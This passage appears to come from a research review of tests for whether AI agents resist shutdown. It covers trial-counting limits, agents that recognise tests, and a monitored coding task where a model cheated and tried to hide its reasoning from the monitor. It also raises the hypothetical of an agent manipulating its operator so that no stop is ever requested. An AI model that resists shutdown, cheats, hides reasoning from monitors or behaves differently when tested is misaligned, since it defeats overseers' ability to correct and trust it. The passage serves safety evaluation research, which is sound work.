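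Trials that share a task are not fully independent. Grok 4.6 did not resist in any of 3,000 trials on SWE-bench Verified, which would suggest an upper limit of 0.1% on its resistance rate if the trials were independent. But those trials came from 50 tasks. If resistance depended entirely on the task, they would count as only 50 trials and the limit would be about 6%. Biyani and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks when they estimate uncertainty, and they note that an observed rate of zero does not establish zero risk.

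These limits also apply only to requests and settings like those tested. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in actual use. Biyani and colleagues asked two outside models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their average estimate was 0.95 or higher for the two benchmarks and 0.79 for the developers' sessions, close to the 0.81 for genuine transcripts. Replaying real work therefore makes a test harder to recognise. But all these tests gave the agents their goals in the prompt, and Biyani and colleagues point out that a model might resist more for a goal it had acquired in training.

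Vigilance needs a different kind of test, because inserting a shutdown request skips the step at which the agent might have prevented it. Biyani and colleagues observe that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a stop would pass their evaluation perfectly, and they recommend giving agents some influence over whether and when a request is sent. Hudson's coding task already does this, because the monitor's verdict decides whether the model is shut down, and the model can influence that verdict by hiding its reasoning. The attempts to hide had almost no effect, since the monitor still caught nearly every cheat, but a less capable monitor or a tired human might have missed some cheats.

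These experiments did not measure caution. To measure it, a tester would have to let the agent's commands take effect, stop the agent at different points, and check what it left behind, such as a half-moved database or a service that no longer starts.
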